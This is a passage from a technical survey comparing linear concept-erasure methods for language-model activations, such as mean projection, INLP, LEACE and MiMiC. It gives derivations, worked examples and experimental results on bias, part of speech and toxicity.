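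*LEACE* repeated the biography test with a closed-form edit. Among INLP, R-LACE and LEACE, only LEACE brought gender prediction exactly to chance with a small change to the activations, though R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about 100 times faster. The comparison did not include mean projection, which has the same guarantee as LEACE on the data used to fit it and needs less computation because it does not use the covariance matrix.

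Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested mean projection on biographies. With BERT activations, the profession classifier reached 75.2% accuracy with a gap of 0.083 after mean projection, compared with 74.7% and 0.065 after INLP. With word counts instead of BERT, the gap was 0.001 for mean projection and 0.111 for INLP, so neither method was consistently fairer. INLP's smaller gap on BERT may be partly due to a refinement in the original experiment, where the gender classifier was trained in each round only on people from one randomly chosen profession.

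LEACE's results also show the weakness that this refinement addresses. When the profession classifier was not refitted after the edit, LEACE lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and its gap from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction.

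A likely reason is that the edit makes the averages for men and women equal over all biographies, but not among nurses or among surgeons. A refitted classifier can pick up the differences that remain within each profession. Switching to a trained eraser would not help by itself, because an eraser trained on all the biographies together is optimized for the same overall equality. INLP's refinement can also be applied without training, by computing a mean difference within each profession and projecting out all of them, which removes up to one dimension per profession.

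### Parts of speech, and where a model uses them

An eraser that removes too much can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a model. *LEACE* erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. INLP deleted 360 dimensions in this test, and the LEACE method deleted 17. The layer that appeared to matter most depended on the method. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

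LEACE's result is more credible than INLP's, because deleting 360 of 768 dimensions, as INLP does, would disturb much besides grammar. LEACE's result is also surprising, because linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. Anyone using only INLP would have missed this discrepancy.

To separate the two kinds of damage, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed a grammatical property and then gave the model the correct labels back. If the model had lost only that property, its word predictions should recover. For syntactic dependencies, which describe how words in a sentence relate to one another, accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP. For fine-grained parts of speech, the figures were 97% and 92%. With just 12 coarse categories, where INLP had removed far fewer dimensions, accuracy recovered fully after all three methods.

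They advise trying mean projection first, because it is the most efficient, and adding LEACE if the control tests reveal a problem.

### Why probes damage other features

Besides the problem of removing many directions, INLP can get even the first direction wrong when the concept is easy to isolate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a setting that should favour the probe. Some coordinates hold the concept, others hold features for a different task, and the concept coordinates alone are enough for perfect accuracy. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points.

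An example with four points shows what goes wrong, where the first coordinate is the task feature and the second is the concept feature. The points (1, 1) and (−1, 3) have the concept, and (−1, −1) and (1, −3) lack it.

A probe that uses only the second coordinate classifies all four points correctly, and the nearest points are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies them correctly, but every point is about 1.41 units from its boundary. The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses the direction (1, 1), although the task feature doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues' proof relies on the same effect. If the task features line up with the concept among the points nearest the boundary, tilting the probe slightly towards the task features always widens the margin.

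When INLP projects out (1, 1), both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) move to (0, 0), so two points with opposite task features become identical. The other two points become (−2, 2) and (2, −2), which can still be separated by concept, so part of the concept remains. Later rounds can't recover the lost task information, because each round is another projection. The mean difference in this example is (0, 4), so mean projection deletes the second coordinate and leaves the task feature unchanged.

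Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on three real datasets and a synthetic one. They began with task classifiers trained not to use the concept, so a good eraser should have had almost no effect on them. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy ended below 60%.

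Stopping INLP earlier is not a safe remedy, because its projections can mix the concept into the features that the classifier relies on. This happened on the synthetic data when task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time. Accuracy first dropped after several rounds, and by then changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began.

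Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every removal method built on a probe will fail in similar ways. That seems too broad for a binary concept. An exact R-LACE also trains a probe, but it removes δ rather than the probe's direction, whichever features the probe relies on. However, if the task feature is correlated with the concept over the whole dataset, and not just near the boundary, δ points partly along the task feature, so mean projection removes some of it too.

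### When training is worth the cost

For a single binary concept and linear probes, a trained eraser has no advantage over the difference between the two class means. It might have one in a few other situations.

A trained eraser can be useful when a concept has many values and the edit may remove only a few dimensions. Making the averages of 18 classes coincide, for example, takes 17 directions. If the edit can remove only three, the concept will remain partly readable whichever three are chosen. The best choice depends on the aim. A formula gives the directions that most reduce the covariance between activations and labels, because R-LACE's minimax game has an exact solution for losses of that kind. No such formula exists for doing the most harm to a logistic regression classifier, so R-LACE's search is a reasonable way to choose the directions for that aim.

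The case for training an eraser is stronger when the two classes have equal averages but their distributions still differ in shape. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a classifier, uses its gradients to project the activations, and repeats this with a new classifier, because several different surfaces can often separate the same two groups. Accuracy or a fairness measure determines when to stop. Such a method can target differences that no mean projection affects, but it loses the guarantee that comes with equal averages, and measuring how well it worked requires new nonlinear probes.

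## Limiting damage when activations are correlated

A single mean projection blocks linear probes as well as any trained eraser. However, it usually moves activations further than necessary, because an input's component along δ also includes variation unrelated to the concept. LEACE also subtracts a multiple of δ, but it determines how much to subtract by measuring the activation along a better direction.

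### Whiten, project, unwhiten

LEACE works in three steps. The first, whitening, subtracts the overall average activation μ and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The whitened activations are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction. The second step projects out the mean difference, which in the new coordinates is Σ^(−1/2)δ. The third step undoes the whitening.

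For a binary concept the steps collapse into one line. Write y for the whitened activation and u for the whitened mean difference. The projection subtracts (u·y)/(u·u) times u. Unwhitening turns u back into δ, and writing out the two dot products gives

$$X' = X - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Mean projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of δ from each activation. Mean projection computes the multiple from the activation's component along δ, while LEACE uses the component along Σ⁻¹δ, the discriminant direction.

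In the running example, μ is (0, 0) and the discriminant direction is (1, 9). The point (4, 2) scores 4 + 18 = 22 along this direction and δ scores 20, so LEACE subtracts 22/20 = 1.1 times δ, or (2.2, 2.2), which leaves (1.8, −0.2). Mean projection subtracted (3, 3) from the same point. The matching input without the concept, (2, 0), scores 2, so LEACE subtracts only (0.2, 0.2), which also leaves (1.8, −0.2).

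With more than two classes, the second step projects out all the whitened differences between class averages together.

### The smallest edit that works

An affine edit subtracts some amount from each coordinate of the activation. For coordinate i, write that amount as v·(X − μ) plus a constant. The class averages become equal only if the amount differs between the classes by δᵢ on average, so v·δ = δᵢ. A constant can only add to the squared change, so the best constant is zero. The task is then to find the v with the smallest variance, vᵀΣv. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

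(v·δ)² ≤ (vᵀΣv)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

so the variance is at least δᵢ²/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and it is that small only when v is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. This is the LEACE edit. Adding up the coordinates gives its mean squared change:

$$\text{cost of LEACE} = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

In the running example this is 8 ÷ (40/19) = 3.8.

The argument applies to each coordinate separately, so the same edit stays optimal even if some coordinates matter more than others. *LEACE* proves this for every squared distance that comes from an inner product, so we don't need to decide in advance which directions are most important to preserve.

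Some of the damage is unavoidable because the class averages have to meet. Moving them accounts for p(1 − p)|δ|², which is 2.0 in the example. The other 1.8 arises because the edit also removes some of the ordinary variation within each class. If every input's label is known, subtracting (Z − p)δ avoids this second part, since it moves every input in a class by the same amount. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, derives this "oracle" version in a blog post. It works for a labelled dataset but not for a deployed model, whose inputs have no labels.

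### What mean projection costs

Suppose mean projection also leaves the overall average where it was, by measuring X − μ instead of X. Its mean squared change is then the variance of the activations along δ:

$$\text{cost of mean projection} = \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta}{|\delta|^2}$$

In the example this is 56/8 = 7.0. The unavoidable part is still 2.0, but the scatter now contributes 5.0. Dividing one cost by the other gives the damage ratio,

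$$R = \frac{(\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta)(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta)}{|\delta|^4},$$

which is 1.84 here. R equals 1 exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, and the two edits are then identical.

How large R can get depends on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. Call these eigenvalues M and m. Every eigenvalue λ lies between them, so (λ − m)(λ − M) ≤ 0, which rearranges to λ + mM/λ ≤ m + M. Now average this over the eigenvectors, weighting each by the share of δ's squared length that lies along it. The result is a + mMb ≤ m + M, where a = δᵀΣδ/|δ|² and b = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ/|δ|². Since a + mMb is at least 2√(mMab), and R is the product ab,

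$$R \le \frac{(m+M)^2}{4mM} = \frac{(1+\kappa)^2}{4\kappa}$$

This is Kantorovich's inequality. In the running example, κ is about 5.4 for the total covariance, which gives a bound of 1.89. The actual ratio is close to this bound because δ lies almost midway between the directions of greatest and least variance. With κ = 100 the bound is 25.5, and for large κ it is roughly κ/4.

R is far below that bound when the concept stands out clearly along δ, because LEACE must also make a mean squared change of at least p(1 − p)|δ|² to the activations. If the classes are equally common and their means are g within-class standard deviations apart along δ, then R is at most 1 + 4/g². At g = 4, where a threshold along δ classifies about 98% of normally distributed inputs correctly, the mean squared change from mean projection is at most 25% larger than from LEACE. In the running example, g is only 1.26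 and the limit is 3.5. Computing this limit requires only the scores along δ, not a covariance matrix, so it is a good first test of whether LEACE is worth the extra work.

The plain formula for mean projection uses X rather than X − μ, so it projects through the origin. This adds (μ·δ)²/|δ|², the squared component of the mean activation along δ, to the mean squared change in the activations. If every activation in the example is shifted 10 units along the first coordinate, the mean squared change rises from 7 to 57. The extra change destroys no information because it shifts all inputs equally. A predictor fitted afterwards can adjust its intercept to compensate, but one fitted beforehand receives inputs far from those it was trained on. Adding the mean's component back avoids this problem and does not affect linear probes.

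### The same information in a different place

The smaller edit preserves the same information as the larger one, because both send only multiples of δ to zero. In the running example, mean projection turns an activation (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂) times (0.5, −0.5), and LEACE turns it into (x₁ − x₂) times (0.9, −0.1), so both keep only the value of x₁ − x₂.

Mean projection changes any activation only by a multiple of δ, and adding a multiple of δ to an activation doesn't change LEACE's output. Applying LEACE after mean projection therefore gives the same result as applying LEACE alone. For example, mean projection takes (4, 2) to (1, −1), and LEACE takes both points to (1.8, −0.2). Likewise, applying mean projection after LEACE gives the same result as mean projection alone, so anyone who has one output and the two formulas can compute the other.

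Every linear score available after one edit is therefore available after the other, with different weights. A reader retrained with no penalty on its weights can reach the same lowest loss on either output. An attacker's neural network can too, because its first layer can undo the difference between the edits, so LEACE offers no more privacy than mean projection.

A frozen reader is different because its weights cannot adapt. A four-point example from *LEACE* illustrates this. The first coordinate and the label are independent, and each is 1 or −1 at random. The second coordinate is their sum. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, while LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first, the best available guess at its old value. The mean squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. A frozen reader that relied on the second coordinate can use the copy as a partial substitute,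 though a retrained reader has no use for it.

LEACE has the same advantage over mean projection for every frozen linear reader whose weights w satisfy w·δ ≠ 0. Either edit changes the reader's score by w·δ times the multiple of δ that the edit subtracts, and the mean squared change is R times larger under mean projection. If w·δ = 0, neither edit changes the score. When someone edits activations partway through a language model, the later layers are a frozen reader. They are not linear, so R is only a rough guide to the damage there, but LEACE has the most to offer in this situation.

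Retrained readers can also be affected if their training favours small weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) takes logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights and rewrites it in whitened coordinates, where the penalty on each coordinate is divided by that coordinate's original variance. This biases the reader towards directions in which activations vary a lot. In the running example, the surviving number has a variance of 8.2 after LEACE and 5.0 after mean projection, so the penalty for the same score is 39% smaller after LEACE. The bias can remain even without the penalty. If a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the same bias.

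This preference does not always help. In a synthetic test, Holstege and colleagues enlarged a misleading feature fivefold and made it agree with the label in 90% of training examples. Ordinary logistic regression relied on that feature. After whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect on data where the feature no longer agreed with the label, as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. Whitening also makes the choice between LEACE and mean projection irrelevant to a retrained reader, because their whitened outputs are rotations of each other and rotation does not change a penalty on squared weights.

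### Erasing at every layer

The frozen-reader advantage matters most when edits accumulate. In 2023 *LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from the input to every layer of a language model. It fits and applies an edit at the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the second layer, fits the next edit there, and continues through the model. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model would be simpler but may leave some of the concept in place, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Storing the activations between steps took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them saves the space, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

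The experiment removed part of speech from two families of models, LLaMA and Pythia, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the edits and another 4.2 million to test them. It compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that for a binary concept is the same as mean projection through the origin. A control erased the same number of random directions as the concept occupied. The figures below are prediction losses in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting each token from overall token frequencies alone.

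| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL made LLaMA-7B perform worse than the frequency baseline, which ignores context. A researcher using only SAL would have concluded that the model depends on part of speech far more than the LEACE result suggests. But LEACE also made the two larger Pythia models perform worse than this baseline, and we can learn little from models in that state about how they normally use grammar.

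The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of the covariance matrix. SAL lacks the offset that preserves the mean activation, so some of the gap between 1.73 and 3.24 may come from SAL shifting every activation at every layer. Testing a version of SAL that preserves the mean would have separated the two causes.

At particular layers of some models, applying LEACE made the activations grow until the computation failed. Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector. In the running example it takes (1, −1) to (1.8, −0.2), which is 28% longer. With an exact Σ this cannot happen on average, because LEACE lowers the total variance by exactly the mean squared change it makes to the activations. Growth across a whole dataset therefore points to numerical error or to inputs unlike those used for fitting. The remedy in *LEACE* was to mix the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one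 whenever the total variance rose, in proportions that restored the original variance. Any such mixture still sends δ to zero, so the protection against linear probes remains.

### Steering as a special case

People who steer models often apply mean projection during generation without calling it erasure. *MidSteer* proves that this is identical to LEACE if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance. Weaker conditions are enough: the two are also identical if δ is an eigenvector of Σ and the overall mean has no component along δ.

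The experiments in *MidSteer* compare the two edits on activations that nobody has standardised. One set removes the concept of horses from the self-attention outputs at every layer. The edited model then answers 80 prompts such as a request for a short story about a horse, ten times each, and a second language model rates from 0 to 10 how relevant each answer is to horses. The same prompts about motorcycles, cows, pigs, dogs and legislators measure the side effects. A strength setting multiplies the amount subtracted, and a strength of 1 is ordinary erasure. These are the ratings for Qwen2.5-7B, with the five other topics averaged:

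| Strength | Steering, horses | Steering, other topics | LEACE, horses | LEACE, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |

At strength 3, LEACE kept the model from writing about horses and hardly affected the other topics, while steering damaged everything. The contrast was weaker on Llama-2-7B, where LEACE at strength 3 lowered horses to 0.2 but also lowered the other topics to about 4.0, while steering lowered them to 2.5.

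These results do not strictly test erasure. At strength 1, the only setting to which the theorem applies, neither edit changed the ratings much. One likely reason is that the word "horse" also reaches later layers by routes other than self-attention. At strength 3, the edit turns the mean difference into −2δ, so a linear probe on the edited outputs could detect the concept again, with the sign reversed. The damage from each edit grows with the square of the strength, so tripling the strength leaves R unchanged but makes the absolute gap nine times larger. The steering edit, like SAL, also lacks the offset, so the covariance matrix may not account for all of the difference between the edits.

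*MidSteer* then derives an edit that replaces one concept with another, using the smallest affine change that makes the activations covary with the first concept as they previously did with the second. Switching toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat at strength 5 lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, and ratings for unrelated concepts stayed at about 8.5 out of 10. Steering at the same strength left toxicity at 0.380 and cut the unrelated ratings to 3.1. The benefit was less clear on Qwen2.5-14B. Steering lowered toxicity to 0.239, slightly below the replacement edit's best result at any strength, but it also reduced helpfulness from 0.081 to 0.031, whereas the replacement edit left helpfulness unchanged.

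### How uneven real activations are

LEACE would hardly be worth computing if activations varied about equally in all directions, but in language models they do not. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the variation is highly uneven and differs from layer to layer, and that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate the distances between activations. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured what single layers of a Llama model add to the activation on 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. Each layer's contributions clustered in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. These figures may overstate the unevenness somewhat, because a sample with no more vectors than dimensions looks uneven even when the underlying distribution is even.

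Such figures suggest that κ is large, so R could be large too, but they do not determine R. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out that IsoScore*, a widely used measure of unevenness, depends only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, not on the eigenvectors. R depends on both. For the same eigenvalues, R is 1 if δ lies along an eigenvector and reaches Kantorovich's bound if δ is split equally between the widest and narrowest directions. Two concepts at the same layer of the same model can therefore have very different values of R, so R has to be computed for each concept.

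### Estimating the covariance

Unlike mean projection, LEACE needs Σ, which has over 8 million distinct entries for a 4,096-dimensional activation. Errors in Σ make the edit larger than necessary, possibly larger than mean projection's, but they don't weaken the protection against linear probes, because δ still goes to zero if any other positive definite matrix replaces Σ in the LEACE formula.

The estimated covariance matrix has no inverse when there are no more examples than dimensions, and its inverse is unreliable when there are only slightly more. Some directions then happen to show almost no variance in the sample, and LEACE treats them as if they measured the concept with almost no noise. For n independent, roughly normal examples in d dimensions, the part of LEACE's damage that comes from scatter is larger on new data by a factor of about 1/(1 − d/n). With 768 dimensions, that factor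 is 4.3 for 1,000 examples and 1.08 for 10,000.

If the change due to scatter in 768 dimensions were the same as in the running example, 1.8 for LEACE and 5.0 for mean projection, LEACE would need about 1,200 examples to match mean projection. The two edits should be compared on held-out activations, because on the fitting data LEACE's change due to scatter appears to be only 1 − d/n times its true minimum, or less than a quarter of it at 1,000 examples.

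The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated Σ with a weighted average of itself and a multiple of the identity matrix with the same total variance. Putting all the weight on the identity turns LEACE into mean projection, so intermediate weights give a continuous range of edits between the two. All of these edits make the class averages equal.

A formula can set the weight. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, needed stable whitening for a related task, removing from one set of features whatever it strongly shares with another. They used Oracle Approximating Shrinkage, which computes the weight ρ on the identity from the estimated matrix S and the number of examples:

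$$\rho = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{(1-\tfrac{2}{d})\operatorname{tr}(S^2)+\operatorname{tr}(S)^2}{(n-\tfrac{2}{d})\left(\operatorname{tr}(S^2)-\operatorname{tr}(S)^2/d\right)}\right\}$$

Here tr is the trace. The weight falls as the number of examples grows, and it is large when the estimated variances are nearly equal. Suppose that in the running example, the estimate from 50 examples exactly equals the true Σ. Then ρ is 144/(49 × 34), or about 0.09, and the measuring direction moves from (1, 9) to about (1, 6.1). This protects against a bad estimate and raises the damage only from 3.80 to 3.83.

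This method pulls every eigenvalue towards the average by the same proportion. Holstege and colleagues used a nonlinear method by Ledoit and Wolf that adjusts each eigenvalue separately, which suits activations with a few very large variances and many small ones.

Estimating Σ does not require concept labels, so large samples are often easy to get. *MidSteer* estimated it from 50,000 general prompts, updating running totals so that no activations had to be stored. The estimate took less than half an hour for Qwen2.5-14B and was reused for every concept. On Llama-2-7B, results changed little beyond about 5,000 prompts, each of which contributes many tokens. But if the inputs to be edited differ a lot from general text, a general-purpose Σ no longer minimises the change to their activations.

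Numerical precision can also spoil the estimate. Some models produce a few "massive activations", values so large that rounding errors in the running totals obscure the smallest variances, which matter most when inverting Σ. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) recommends 64-bit totals when the largest singular value of the activation matrix exceeds about 100,000, and treats 32-bit totals as sufficient below about 1,000. If the activations were recorded in a lower-precision format, more precise totals cannot restore the lost information.

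## Checking whether equal means leave anything behind

Mean projection and LEACE both remove an activation's position along δ and keep everything else. If the classes are still distributed differently in what remains, a nonlinear probe can find the concept there after either edit.

### Shifted copies of one distribution

In the best case, the two classes have exactly the same shape and lie δ apart. If X₀ is a random activation without the concept, then X₀ + δ is distributed like an activation with it. Applying mean projection, written P, gives

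P(X₀ + δ) = PX₀ + Pδ = PX₀,

because P sends δ to zero. The edited classes then have the same distribution, so no probe of any kind can do better than guessing. The classes can be skewed or clumped, provided that both are skewed or clumped in the same way. Linear discriminant analysis assumes shifted copies that are also normally distributed. The running example fits that model, so mean projection removes all information about the concept there.

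The classes don't have to be perfect copies. Each activation may move by its own multiple of δ, because P removes any multiple. This looser condition is necessary as well as sufficient, since whenever the edited classes have the same distribution, the original activations from the two classes can always be paired so that partners differ only by a multiple of δ.

### The condition for normal classes

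Suppose each class is normal but has its own covariance matrix, Σ₁ with the concept and Σ₀ without it. A normal distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance. Mean projection already makes the means equal, so the concept is gone exactly when the edited covariances are equal too. With D = Σ₁ − Σ₀, this means PDP = 0. Substituting P = I − δδᵀ/(δ·δ) and solving for D gives

$$D=\delta a^\top+a\,\delta^\top,\qquad a=\frac{D\delta}{\delta\cdot\delta}-\frac{\delta^\top D\,\delta}{2(\delta\cdot\delta)^2}\,\delta$$

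The covariances may differ in how activations vary along δ and in how position along δ co-varies with other directions, but they must be identical on the subspace orthogonal to δ.

Classes that look very different can still pass. Let δ be (2, 2) as before, and give one class the covariance diag(9, 1) and the other diag(1, 9). The first has variances of 9 and 1 with no covariance, and the second swaps the variances, so one cloud of points is wide and the other is tall. At right angles to δ, both have a variance of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the edited classes are identical. D is diag(8, −8) and a is (2, −2).

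The condition is very hard to meet in high dimensions. With 768 dimensions, D has 295,296 independent entries, of which the vector a accounts for 768 and the condition fixes the rest. Real activations will never meet the condition exactly, so the practical question is how much a probe gains from the mismatch.

### A case that fails

Now suppose the class with the concept has covariance diag(9, 1) and the class without it has covariance diag(1, 1). Mean projection keeps only the position along (1, −1). Both classes have mean zero along that direction, but the variance is 5 with the concept and 1 without it.

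Points far from zero are therefore more likely to have the concept. The two normal densities cross at a distance of about 1.42 from zero. A classifier that answers "concept present" beyond that distance and "concept absent" within it is right for 53% of inputs with the concept and 84% of those without it, or about 68% overall if the classes are equally common. A classifier can reach the same 68% after LEACE.

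This rule uses the absolute value, which no linear probe can compute. A quadratic probe can, because it also weights the squares and products of coordinates. *WAQS* (2026) derives the best probe for normally distributed classes, which is quadratic when the covariances differ and linear when they are equal. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend the theorem about linear guardedness to quadratic probes. A quadratic probe is a linear probe on a longer list that contains the coordinates and all their squares and products. By the same proof, it is useless under every convex loss when the classes have equal averages on that list, which means equal means and equal covariances. The converse also holds for cross-entropy, the multi-class version of logistic loss. For cubic probes, the condition also includes equal averages of triple products, and higher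 degrees follow the same pattern.

Many small differences can be worse than one large one. If the variance along a single direction is 10% higher in one class, the best rule for guessing the class from that direction is right only about 51% of the time, so inspecting directions one by one would show almost nothing. But if the same 10% difference occurs independently in all 767 directions at right angles to δ, a probe that adds up the squared coordinates, each divided by its usual variance, is right about 82% of the time.

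Activations may be close enough to normal for these calculations to be useful. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that scores along probe directions are largely normal within each class. This evidence is limited because a high-dimensional distribution with several clusters can look normal along most single directions.

### How far the classes have to move

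Optimal transport offers another way to compare the classes. It looks for the map that turns one distribution into the other with the least average squared movement, and that smallest movement is the squared Wasserstein distance, W₂². For normal classes it has a formula:

$$W_2^2=|\delta|^2+\operatorname{trace}\!\left(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1-2\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)$$

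The first term measures how far the mean moves, and the trace measures how much the shape changes. When both covariance matrices are diagonal, the trace is the sum of the squared differences between the standard deviations.

The map is affine. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives it as T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), where m₁ and m₂ are the old and new means and the matrix A transforms the old covariance into the new one. If the covariances are equal, A is the identity and the map just adds the mean difference, m₂ − m₁. Steering by adding a mean difference is therefore optimal transport under the shifted-copies assumption.

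In the failing case, the first coordinate has standard deviation 3 with the concept and 1 without it, while the second has standard deviation 1 in both groups. The difference in standard deviations contributes (3 − 1)² = 4 to the squared Wasserstein distance and the difference in means contributes 8, for a total of 12. The optimal map from inputs with the concept to inputs without it shifts the mean and also divides each deviation from the mean in the first coordinate by 3. It sends the point (4, 2) to (0, 0), whereas a pure shift sends it to (2, 0).

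The mean accounts for 8 of the 12 units, but this share does not measure how much of the concept is removed by removing the mean difference. If δ were ten times longer, the mean's share would rise to 800 of 804, yet the rule on the absolute value would still be right 68% of the time. In the earlier example of a wide class and a tall one, the mean's share is only 8 of 16, yet mean projection removes the concept completely.

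The two measures disagree because transport cost depends on absolute distances, while a probe's accuracy depends on ratios. A probe can reach the same 68% accuracy on a direction with variances of 0.05 and 0.01 as on one with variances of 5 and 1, but matching the smaller pair's standard deviations adds only about 0.015 to the transport cost. Some of the shape cost may also lie along δ, where mean projection removes the difference anyway. If the classes are not normally distributed, the formula gives only a lower bound on the true transport cost, so it may overstate the mean's share even as a measure of movement.

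### Matching covariances as well as means

An edit can also remove differences in covariance. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) derive two affine maps that transform only one class to match the other's statistics. Mean matching makes the smallest mean squared change that equalises the means, which is a shift by the mean difference. MiMiC makes the smallest such change that equalises both means and covariances. Its formula is the same as for optimal transport between normal distributions, but it equalises the covariances even when the classes aren't normally distributed, provided both covariance matrices have full rank.

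MiMiC also addresses a weakness of mean projection on word embeddings, where words with the same stereotype stayed close together after the edit. Singh and colleagues prove that after MiMiC, two inputs from the same class are on average as far apart as two inputs from different classes. The average squared distance between two independent activations from the class with the concept is 2 trace(Σ₁). Between the classes it is trace(Σ₀) + trace(Σ₁) + |δ|². MiMiC makes the means and covariances of the classes equal, so the two distances are the same. The result covers only the average over all pairs, so nearest neighbours could still share a label more often than chance.

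Singh and colleagues tested both maps on the biographies dataset, moving the activations of men's biographies towards those of women's. To decide which biographies to move, they used a small neural network that predicted gender from the activation with 96.8% accuracy. They then trained a new profession classifier on the edited activations. Each cell below gives the true-positive-rate gap between men and women, followed by the classifier's accuracy.

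| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155, 79.9% | 0.168, 67.6% | 0.143, 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137, 79.7% | 0.093, 67.0% | 0.133, 79.5% |
| Mean matching | 0.141, 79.7% | 0.094, 67.0% | 0.139, 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093, 78.5% | 0.070, 66.0% | 0.085, 78.3% |

Mean matching did about as well as LEACE, as expected, since both edits equalise only the means. MiMiC reduced the gap much further on BERT and Llama, but accuracy was roughly one percentage point lower than with the other edits. Although the profession classifier is linear, the gap depends on the spread of its scores as well as their averages. MiMiC also did best on nearest neighbours, with about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours sharing its gender, which is what chance predicts for a dataset that is 52% male.

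Covariances don't always matter. Singh and colleagues also tried to stop a sentiment classifier from treating tweets in African-American English differently from tweets in Standard American English. They varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were associated in the training data. Before the edits, a stronger association produced a larger gap between the dialects. With either map, the gap no longer depended on that association, and mean matching reduced the bias about as much as MiMiC did.

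The third test measured toxicity in text generated by GPT-2 Large. At each generation step, if the last activation was closer to the toxic average, the edit moved it towards the non-toxic class. The model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored them. The average score of the most toxic continuation fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with mean matching and 0.29 with MiMiC. The share classified as toxic fell from 25% to 16% and 9%, respectively. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7. DExperts, the most effective of the methods compared, reduced the toxic share to 2%, but the competing methods require extra training or gradient calculations during generation.

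These edits move one class onto the other instead of removing the distinction from both. Singh and colleagues consider this the better aim for toxicity, because a model that cannot distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text.

### When the edit uses the label

Label-dependent edits can be gentler than projections because they don't have to delete a dimension. The simplest is Oracle LEACE, which subtracts (Z − p)δ. When the classes are equally common, it moves each activation by δ/2 towards the other class. EleutherAI derives it by regressing the activation on the label, keeping the residual, and adding back the overall mean. If the class distributions differ only by a shift, Oracle LEACE makes them identical and keeps every dimension.

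Equalising the class means can make a concept easier to find if the classes differ in more than their means. Suppose half the inputs have the concept, and a coordinate that is always 0 or 1 is 1 for 60% of them and 40% of the others. Guessing the concept from this coordinate is right 60% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from the coordinate for every input with the concept and adds 0.1 for every other input. The means, which were 0.6 and 0.4, both become 0.5, so the concept is linearly guarded. But inputs with the concept now have the value −0.1 or 0.9, and the others have 0.1 or 1.1, so a nonlinear probe can identify the concept every time.

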